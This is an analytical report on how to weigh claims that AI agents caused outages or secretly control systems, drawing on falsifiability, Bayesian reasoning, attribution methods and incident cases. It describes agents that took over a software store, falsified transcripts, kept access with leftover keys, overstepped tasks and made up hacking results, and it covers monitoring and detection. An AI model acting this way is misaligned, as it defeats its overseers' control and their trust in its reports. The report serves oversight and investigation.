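The day after Mullin's interview, Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, predicted that huge numbers of people would keep blaming AI for the grounded flights whatever new evidence came out. Nobody has run a poll that could check this. But some versions of the AI theory are compatible with any possible evidence, so people don't have to be stubborn to keep believing them.

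Suppose someone claims that a perfectly hidden AI decides which payments a bank sends. If auditors find no trace of the AI, the claimant can say it hid well. If backup logs in another building match the bank's own, the claimant can say the AI altered both. A bank under perfectly hidden control would look exactly like a bank with no AI in charge, so no observation can count for or against the claim.

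The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, but nobody can find out by checking.

The looser claim that some AI somewhere secretly controls some payment system isn't falsifiable either, because however many audits come back clean, nobody can check every system. The sceptic's claim that no AI does this is falsifiable, because a single confirmed case would refute it and prove the looser claim. It therefore makes more sense to ask believers for a case than to ask sceptics to prove that none exists.

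Mullin put the burden of proof on doubters. "I don't always believe in coincidences, until I'm proven wrong," he told Fox News, according to The New Republic. But nobody could disprove the theory he repeated, because he named no program for investigators to examine.

### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

A falsifiable claim can still pass a test that was too easy. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that a claim gains credibility by passing a "severe" test, one that would probably have detected a flaw if there was one. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) describes her converse principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding a flaw.

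This also applies to reassurances. Suppose the invented bank announces that no AI secretly controls its payments, citing an audit that found a name and a listed owner for every account. In the hidden-control story, staff mistake the AI's accounts for routine maintenance programs, so those accounts would pass the audit too.

A stricter test would check a specific detail of the story, that whenever an engineer closes one of the AI's accounts, another of its accounts restores the access. The auditors could ask each listed owner what the account is for, close every account that nobody vouches for, and watch for a month. If no access comes back, that would be evidence against this version of the story.

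To judge whether a test is severe by Mayo's definition, an investigator has to know what would probably happen if the claim were false. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that she gives no general way to work this out. This is a problem for claims of hidden control because "no AI did it" covers a bad update, a full disk, a thief and many other causes, each of which would leave different evidence. Investigators have to list these rival explanations before they can say how well a test distinguishes them from hidden control.

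A claim of hidden control has to be precise before anyone can test it. Someone who suspects hidden control at a bank, for example, can name the system involved, the period, the resource it controlled and a trace that this control would have left.

| | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System | The banks | This bank's payment queue |
| Period | For some time now | 1 January to 31 March |
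| Resource | Control | The power to hold back payments above £10,000 |
| Trace | None | Held payments in the ledger with no matching approval |

An auditor can now compare the ledger with the list of approvals. If every held payment has a genuine approval, the claim is false. The believer could reply that the AI forged the approvals, but that is a new claim, which needs its own trace. The believer could also make the same claim about another bank. Precision therefore has a drawback for sceptics too, since refuting one precise claim does not refute the others.

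### How much a piece of evidence should change the odds

*Error and Inference* (2011), a critique of Mayo's approach from the Bayesian school of statistics, questions why a Bayes factor would not do the same job. In simple cases a Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, or how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

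The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before anyone investigates, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI agent acting without authority caused a particular outage. The odds are then 1 to 9,999.

Two weeks later, the company still hasn't explained the outage. Suppose companies stay silent that long in 90 per cent of cases where an agent was responsible, perhaps from embarrassment, and in 50 per cent of other cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,600. Anyone who found the theory far-fetched before the silence should still find it so.

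Then an investigator finds a transcript in which an agent shuts down the same system at the same minute. Suppose the chance of finding such a transcript is 50 per cent if an agent did it, and 1 in 100,000, through mistake or forgery, if no agent did. The likelihood ratio is then 50,000. With the same starting probability of 1 in 10,000, the odds that an agent did it become 50,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 83 per cent.

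It would take sixteen pieces of evidence, each as strong as the company's silence, to make the theory more likely than not. They would also have to be independent, and suspicious details often aren't. A company that says nothing for two weeks will probably also refuse interviews and delay its report, and one instruction from its lawyers may explain all three.

The 83 per cent is the probability that an agent overstepped, and showing hidden control would require further findings. The figure also depends heavily on how rare misleading transcripts are. If the chance of finding one produced by mistake or forgery is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio falls to 500 and the probability that the agent overstepped falls to about 5 per cent.

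### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence against hidden control, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a real case. If the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing multiplies the odds of hidden control by one minus the chance of detection. A search with a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real case therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8, while one with a 95 per cent chance multiplies them by 0.05.

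| Probability before the search | After a search with 20% power | After a search with 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 50% | 44% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 31% |

The detection power for a perfectly hidden AI is zero, so searching never changes the odds, which is Popper's problem expressed in numbers. The bottom row also shows that someone who starts out convinced can reasonably keep some suspicion after one good search, but not after many independent ones.

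The power of a search, meaning its chance of detecting a threat that exists, depends on the kind of threat. Mullin was 98 per cent certain that there had been no cyberattack, partly because no suspicious traffic was found. If he had thought an attack 10 per cent likely beforehand, and the search raised no false alarms, it would have needed about an 82 per cent chance of detecting a real attack to justify that certainty. The same search might have almost no chance of detecting an AI agent that uses an account the bank gave it.

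Auditors can estimate how likely a search is to find hidden accounts by planting harmless fake ones and counting how many it finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, the estimate is 95 per cent, though with so few accounts the true figure could be as low as about 75. A capable agent might also hide its accounts better than the auditors hid theirs. Companies that search their own records can easily overestimate how likely they are to find a problem, as Anthropic did when its first review missed an incident.

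### Records in the wrong hands

The companies under suspicion usually hold the records that could best settle a case. According to Bollinger and colleagues, outsiders rarely see traces such as the reasoning data that AI companies keep and the internal logs of requests between programs. Some companies let business customers stop recording what a model reads and writes. When an agent is built into another firm's software, the supplier can compare its behaviour across hundreds of customers, but each customer sees only its own share of that behaviour.

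A company can also decide how much of an incident outsiders investigate. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI defined the Hugging Face incident as running from 7 to 13 July, although agents had taken over its software store in June. A commenter on their report objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

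One specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that stories of AI "going rogue" can help a company by making its product look powerful to investors. On Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, people apparently ran or directed many of the accounts. Outsiders therefore have reason to check a company's alarming claims as well as its denials.

Some secrecy has a better justification, because a full account of how agents broke into a system would help the next attacker. Similarly, a spy agency will not publish its network logs. But the public can't give full weight to evidence it can't examine. Independent investigators can partly remedy this by seeing everything and saying whether the omissions matter. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

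### Different causes, similar traces

Access to the records doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose the invented bank's log shows an unfamiliar account copying payment records to an outside server at three in the morning. There are at least five possible explanations:

- a programmer who has since left the bank set up a backup and told nobody;
- a criminal is using a stolen password;
- a foreign intelligence service is collecting data;
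- a security firm that the bank hired made a mistake in setting up a test;
- an AI agent has gone beyond its task.

Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks mostly try to find out who was responsible. Bollinger and colleagues argue that when AI is involved, investigators must also ask what they are looking at, because the same pattern could come from an agent with the wrong goals, an agent that a criminal has hijacked, or normal software in unusual conditions.

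In interviews, specialists discussed signs that might distinguish AI agents from people. Timing could be one sign, since one agent had worked on a public code site for 56 hours without a break, but an agent can keep office hours if it has a reason to. The specialists had more confidence in excessive thoroughness, such as disguising an entire program when disguising one function would be enough. That sign rests on the judgement of three people, and nobody has tested it on confirmed cases. A software engineer thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences, because agents increasingly use the same devices and channels as people.

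Automatic alarms for unusual behaviour have also worked poorly. A security engineer said of years of attempts, "We never really succeeded at that." Security teams seldom record whether an attack involved AI, since they don't need to know this to stop it, so there are few documented cases to learn from.

Logs can be missing as well as ambiguous. Systems delete old logs to save space, so a gap fits almost every explanation and has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Altered logs are a bigger problem because they look complete. Forgery makes a matching transcript less convincing, but the transcript is still evidence. In the example, the probability fell from 83 to 5 per cent, which is still about 500 times the starting figure. After agents falsified some of the Hugging Face transcripts, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* headed one part of its account "The transcript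 is not evidence", which goes too far.

### Asking the AI

Asking the bank's agent whether it secretly controls the payments would produce only weak evidence, because a language model can write a confession or a denial on request. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, the user told it to write a grovelling apology, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*. The apology shows that the model can follow an instruction, but it is weak evidence of why the model deleted the database.

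There is some evidence that models can report on their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, researchers strengthened a model's internal pattern for writing in capital letters, and the model sometimes reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". But when Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its internal probabilities no better than other models' answers matched them.

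*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can report accurately on themselves, but only inconsistently, and that they make some reports up. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers early evidence that researchers might tell faithful reports from unfaithful ones by examining a model's internals. Outsiders could not use this method on a company's private model without the company's help.

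Developers can also train models to be more candid. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, and the training rewarded that report only for honesty. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4 per cent of the time. This appears to be a share of all runs. If, for example, the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of runs, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its misbehaviour.

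OpenAI found that the missed confessions mostly came from confusion rather than an intent to mislead. It calls the work a proof of concept. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* doubted that the method would last, because a capable model's statement that everything is fine can be as hard to check as the work itself. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had some success with extra training against deception and with prompts that encourage honesty, but they used models they knew to be lying. An investigator at the bank would not know whether the model was lying, and a model that recognised the questioning as a test might answer differently.

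A confession is much more useful if it contains something the investigators did not know and can check. If the bank's agent names an account that nobody has mentioned to it, and investigators find that the account is releasing payments, that finding is strong evidence whatever the agent's reason for naming the account. A vague confession to "taking control" is weak evidence, especially if the agent denies everything when someone rewords the question.

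### Striking cases

People who look for hidden control also decide which findings to publish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

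Summerfield and colleagues at AISI give a similar example from AI. Many accounts of GPT-4 describe how it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and tricked him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but they often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Summerfield and colleagues recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurs and comparing it with a control condition in which the suspected cause is absent.

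The paper came out a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Its criticism of contrived experiments doesn't apply to that attack, because nobody scripted a scenario to make the agents misbehave, but its warning about selection bias still applies to collections of cases. Bollinger and colleagues cite a British think tank that examined more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot conversations and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-like behaviour, or about 0.4 per cent. People are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one, so we can't infer from this figure how common such behaviour is. The number of incidents per month rose almost fivefold in half a year, which might partly reflect more sharing.

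According to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024), Mayo's approach requires checking everything that went into a test, including the parts that researchers did not report. For a claim about hidden control, that would include transcripts in which nothing happened and accounts that turned out to be harmless.

### Acting before there is proof

People who fear hidden control can rightly reply that a claim can be true even if it is hard to test, and that tests would miss an AI that was good at hiding. If people might be unable to regain control afterwards, waiting for proof could leave them too little time to act. Bollinger and colleagues make this argument for building monitoring systems now, while agents still leave traces that outsiders can see.

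Recent events give the reply some support. When Bollinger and colleagues published on 23 June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case of loss of control. Three days later, agents took over OpenAI's software store. By August, the lack of confirmed cases in June looked like a poor reason not to monitor agents.

Precautions can be justified even if hidden control is unlikely. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that hidden control will cost a country's banks £50 billion, an expected loss of £5 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to £2.5 million a year, even though it will almost certainly never stop anything. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the same safeguard is worth only £250,000 a year. Deciding how much to spend therefore still requires an estimate of the probability, which is hard to make when nobody can test the claim.

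Reasons for taking precautions also aren't evidence that something has happened. The case for monitoring AI agents was as good on 12 November as a week later, so it doesn't help establish whether an agent caused the outages in between.

False alarms also do harm. PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance said many friends had asked him whether they should build a bunker or stock up on food and water, and that he told them no. A bank that wrongly suspects an AI and shuts down its payments causes the outage it feared. Engineers who spend a week looking for a rogue agent lose time they could have spent looking for a faulty router.

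When a test looks for something rare, most of its alarms will be false even if the test is good. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) analyses how the starting probability, the false-alarm rate and the power of a test limit what a positive result can show. Suppose a monitoring system catches 95 per cent of outages caused by unauthorised agents and wrongly attributes 1 per cent of other outages to them. If agents cause 1 outage in 10,000, the system will raise about 105 false alarms for every true one. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads an engineer to spend ten minutes reading a log, but it would be intolerable if every alarm stopped the country's payments.

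The invented bank can therefore take cheap precautions without settling how likely hidden control is. Closing unused accounts also keeps out criminals and former employees. Keeping logs for two years instead of two months, with a copy the agents cannot alter, would help explain ordinary failures and make any later search more likely to detect hidden control if it exists.

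## What a credible attribution needs

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an event, and on whose instructions. Long before AI agents existed, security investigators were attributing hidden break-ins to people who tried not to be found. Their methods are a good starting point for judging claims about AI, but they all assume at some point that the culprit is a person or a group of people.

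### Clues that people leave

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Certainty usually falls from one level to the next, and collecting more technical detail doesn't solve this, because malicious code may show exactly how a break-in worked but rarely shows what it was for.

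Evidence other than digital traces can help identify who is responsible. In 1998, US officials discovered that foreign spies had been stealing data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

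Hackers' habits and private lives can also help identify them. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online nickname to a named man and found his photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" pointed to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. In another case, US prosecutors said that five Chinese army officers had set their hacking infrastructure to check for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch.

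An AI agent has no personal photos or lunch breaks that could help identify it. It has no employer in the ordinary sense and no fixed location, since the model may run in one country for a customer in another, through an account owned by someone in a third. Its aims can also shift quickly. Within days, the agents that attacked Hugging Face went from solving a hacking exercise to studying how an imagined grader would mark it. Investigators therefore need to establish which model acted, who was running it, and whether anyone had asked for what it did.

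Some of the old clues may even mislead investigators. Rid and Buchanan suggest that attackers who keep breaking into a target they have already breached may belong to a large organisation with confused management. Bollinger and colleagues treat doing far more than a task requires as one of the best signs of an AI agent. Investigators could therefore attribute the same logged activity to either a badly managed organisation or an AI agent.

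How thoroughly people investigate an intrusion depends on the damage. Rid and Buchanan observe that a company may decide not to investigate an intrusion that seems to have done no harm. This is a particular problem for detecting hidden control, which might do no visible harm.

### When the intruder works for the victim

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) gives investigators a template for recording each step of an attack. It has four main entries, drawn as the corners of a diamond: an adversary uses a capability, such as malicious software, over some infrastructure against a victim. Infrastructure here means the machines and accounts the attacker works through, rather than shared systems such as payment networks.

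Investigators rarely know all four corners at the start. They use the ones they know to find the others, for example by searching one bank's logs for a server used to attack another bank. They then arrange the steps of each attack in order and group similar sequences into campaigns. Each entry has its own confidence value, and an empty corner shows what to look for next.

That discipline would improve many claims about AI. The theory that Mullin passed on, for example, leaves the capability and infrastructure corners empty.

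The Diamond Model fits less well when a bank's own agent oversteps, as when the invented bank's agent turned off the safety check. The agent works through an account on the bank's computers, its capability is a permission the bank gave it, and the victim is the bank. All four corners of the diamond are inside the bank, so there is no outside server to trace. The Diamond Model also assumes that every intrusion has an adversary with an intended goal, but the bank wanted the queue cleared, and the agent may have had no goal beyond that.

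The capability corner is also less informative than it used to be. Investigators could link the malicious programs Stuxnet and Duqu because they shared code that few people had. But anyone can open an account to use a commercial AI model, so identifying the model an attacker used barely narrows the list of suspects.

Bollinger and colleagues applied the Diamond Model to AI, and believe they were the first to apply a framework of this kind to a non-human actor. The framework can work if the investigator makes separate entries for the AI model, its operator and whoever gave the instructions, and is willing to leave the last entry blank.

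### How likely, and on what basis

US intelligence agencies follow a directive called ICD 203, which their coordinating office, the ODNI, publishes. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Likelihood has a fixed vocabulary:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
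| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on things like the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts are not allowed to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A National Intelligence University study found that sentences containing both had confused senior readers.

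An analyst at the invented bank might write: "The overnight agent very likely turned off the safety check. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have seen only the bank's own log." The analyst includes the second sentence so that readers know one new record could change the judgement. Mullin's 98 per cent would count as "almost certain", but the number alone doesn't show how good the evidence is.

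The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and name findings that would change their judgement. These requirements suit claims about AI well.

The scale itself suits them less well, because it begins at 1 per cent. If the chance that an unauthorised agent caused an outage is 1 in 10,000, even "almost no chance" overstates it at least a hundredfold. Confidence is also harder to justify, because analysts know a good deal about how spies and thieves behave but have no collection of confirmed cases of hidden control to compare a new one with. A model's own account of its motive is weak evidence, so a judgement about why it acted will rarely deserve high confidence, even if what it did is almost certain.

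### The evidence for each claim

The five claims about AI need different evidence, and each has to exclude a different rival.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main rival to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Software failure | The faulty code, a record showing that an AI tool wrote or ran it, and a test in which it stops the system | A programmer's mistake or broken equipment |
| Attack with AI | Traces of the break-in, a link to the attacker, and records of what the AI did | An attack with ordinary tools |
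| Overstepping | The agent's instructions and permissions, the transcript of the step, and a matching entry in the affected system's log | Someone authorised the step, or a person used the agent's account |
| Kept resources | Evidence of overstepping, and proof that the agent could still use the account, money or computers after its task | Forgotten leftovers, or a criminal who planted the program and collects the money |
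| Hidden control | Evidence of kept resources, real influence over the system, owners who did not know, and access that survives attempts to remove it | Access that the owners granted and forgot, or ordinary software that restores it |

For any claim about an agent, the investigator needs a timeline that doesn't depend on one party's records. The Hugging Face case is convincing largely because two companies' separate records agreed. Two logs from the same company, or two that the agent could edit, would be much weaker evidence.

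To know what an agent was instructed to do, investigators need the original task, the operator's general rules, the agent's permissions and any replies it received along the way. For example, someone who saw only the original task would have missed AISI's automatic reply telling GPT-6 Astra to use its best judgement.

A transcript shows whether the agent chose the step, and perhaps what alternatives it considered. Investigators should compare the transcript with logs from the affected system, since agents have falsified transcripts.

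Where possible, investigators should also rerun the agent under the same conditions. A model can respond differently each time, so one harmless rerun proves little. If an agent oversteps in 3 per cent of runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's July study, investigators would need about 100 independent reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They would also need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. The model might also detect that the rerun is a test. Reruns are most useful when investigators change one thing at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

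Someone the company does not control should review all this. Hiring an outsider is not enough unless that person can choose the questions, decide which transcripts to read, and publish conclusions the company dislikes.

To prove that an agent has lasting control, investigators also have to try to end it. After copying the records, the bank's engineers could close the suspicious accounts, replace the keys and watch whether the access returns. If it does, they still have to find out what restored it, because companies often use ordinary software that automatically recreates a deleted account if a central list still includes it. With money, the test is whether the agent can still spend it after the owner has tried to freeze or recover it. If an agent restored the access without permission, the bank would have the kind of evidence that no known case has yet supplied for a payment system.

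### Four cases compared

| Evidence | ROME | Hugging Face | German wiki | November outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent timeline | No, the developers matched their own alerts and training records | Yes, from two companies | Public edit history, but no operator's records | Mostly the affected organisations' own accounts |
| Model and operator | Known | Known | Inferred from account names and visits | No agent identified |
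| Instructions | Described by the developers | Known | Unknown | No agent to examine |
| Transcripts | Not public | Outside investigators received nearly 1,200 | None matched to the edits | None |
| Independent review | None known | Yes, within limits that OpenAI agreed | Outsiders found the edits but lack the operator's records | Requested for the FAA, none known for the rest |
| Access or money survived removal | Unknown, as is the wallet's owner | Agents regained access with leftover keys, until OpenAI shut them out | Unknown | No evidence |
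| Strongest claim supported | Overstepping, on the developers' word | Overstepping, and resources kept for about a week | Possible overstepping | None about AI |

The outages differ from the other three cases because nobody has yet identified an agent whose records an investigator could request. The history of Microsoft's July patch could show whether an AI tool wrote the bug, but that would support only the claim of software failure.

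### The spying campaign of 2025

One dispute shows how these standards apply when a company has good evidence but publishes little of it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers had persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

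Claude reportedly did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. It also made things up, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery.

Critics wanted to see the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can search for in their own logs. He also said that the techniques were all standard and already detectable, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted logs to verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated'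 cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked how often people had intervened and which tasks AI had actually sped up.

These requests concern different parts of the claim. Indicators of compromise could help a victim confirm that the attack happened, but an attacker's internet address doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the next command. To check the 80 to 90 per cent figure, outsiders would need the prompts, Claude's responses and the records of human approval. Anthropic cited the speed of the activity, several operations a second, as proof that the AI was working autonomously. That speed rules out a person typing every command, but ordinary scripts can also run that fast.

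The percentage also depends on what one counts. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. The person accounted for between 1 and 14 per cent of the time but made 100 per cent of the choices of target.

Within days, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the framework that gave Claude its tasks, and that building this framework was the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Anthropic had given indicators of compromise to organisations it had information-sharing agreements with, but did not want to publish them.

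A later Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse fits Klein's description. Anthropic found that how users organised the AI's work now distinguished high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill did.

Klein also explained why Anthropic blamed China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. There was further evidence that he could not disclose. These are the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe, but the working hours were presumably visible because people had to approve the AI's work, and an agent running by itself would not have followed that schedule.

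Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own. She suggested they wanted to be noticed. That is possible, but convenience would also explain the choice.

The claim changed as others repeated it. CyberScoop reported in its opening sentence that the hackers had breached "at least 30 different organizations", although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), in asking Anthropic to testify, more carefully described intrusion attempts against about 30 targets. After the hearing on 17 December, Lee described them as US targets in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, although Anthropic had said that they were in multiple countries.

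IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Logan Graham, who heads an Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, spoke at the hearing. Testimony lets lawmakers question a company, but it does not replace an outside examination of the records, and no such examination of this campaign is known.

In the language of ICD 203, hackers very likely used Claude to break into several organisations. That judgement warrants only moderate confidence, because nearly all the public evidence comes from one company that could see only its own side of the attack. How much of the work the AI did is much less certain. Even if every detail is right, people carried out the attack using AI. The hackers may have passed lasting access to other teams afterwards, but people would still have held that access.

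### Ways to get better evidence

Bollinger and colleagues propose using open sources, meaning information anyone can lawfully obtain, to look for signs that people have lost control of an AI system. They list 12 kinds of trace and rate each on how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal. Conversations with AI systems that users have shared publicly score high on both. Budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings are easy to get but less revealing. These records might show, for instance, that a bank had stopped paying staff to check its AI agent.

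They argue that the most reliable place to look is where agents obtain their computing. The most capable models run on the machines of a small number of cloud companies, and an agent that relies on one has to contact those machines every time it reasons. A sudden stream of such traffic from a payment system that supposedly has no agent would be a very good clue that one is present. The same traffic from a bank that openly uses an agent would show only that the agent was working. A small model on hijacked household devices might avoid the cloud companies.

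Bollinger and colleagues say that none of their three preferred methods needs the cooperation of AI developers or national security agencies. This seems optimistic. They rate one of the three, looking for unexpected connections or copies of an agent, as low in feasibility unless regulators have access to private data. They also acknowledge that cloud companies and sellers of model access are the ones who can see the traffic, and that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The method may be most useful for giving an investigator a good reason to ask for private records.

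Lasting identifiers for agents would make those records easier to match, but they identify only agents that use them. An agent that uses a person's password will appear in the log under that person's name.

Companies could make preserved logs more trustworthy by using hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If a bank gave an outsider the hash of each day's log, the bank could not secretly alter the log a year later. Hashes can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written, so they would not have exposed the results that the Hugging Face agents faked at the time.

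Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company can ask for transcripts before anyone has decided which ones matter. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes much closer to this kind of access than the brief investigation at OpenAI, which worked from agreed questions. Even so, when an agent is working at a bank, evaluators at the developer will not usually see the bank's logs. When a stranger runs an open model on rented computers, no AI company is running the model, so evaluators cannot get transcripts this way.

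A developer can also set its own rules for telling the public about incidents, as OpenAI does in its incident-disclosure framework. The weakness of any voluntary framework is that the company can change it and usually decides whether an event qualifies.

Laws can remove some of that choice. As Stix and colleagues note, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report. But the version enacted in 2025 counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that secretly held back payments might not qualify. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report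 it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for an initial report, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours.

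All these deadlines depend on the developer knowing that something has happened. Anthropic's fourth case went unrecognised for about seven months, so a 72-hour deadline would not have begun until August 2026.
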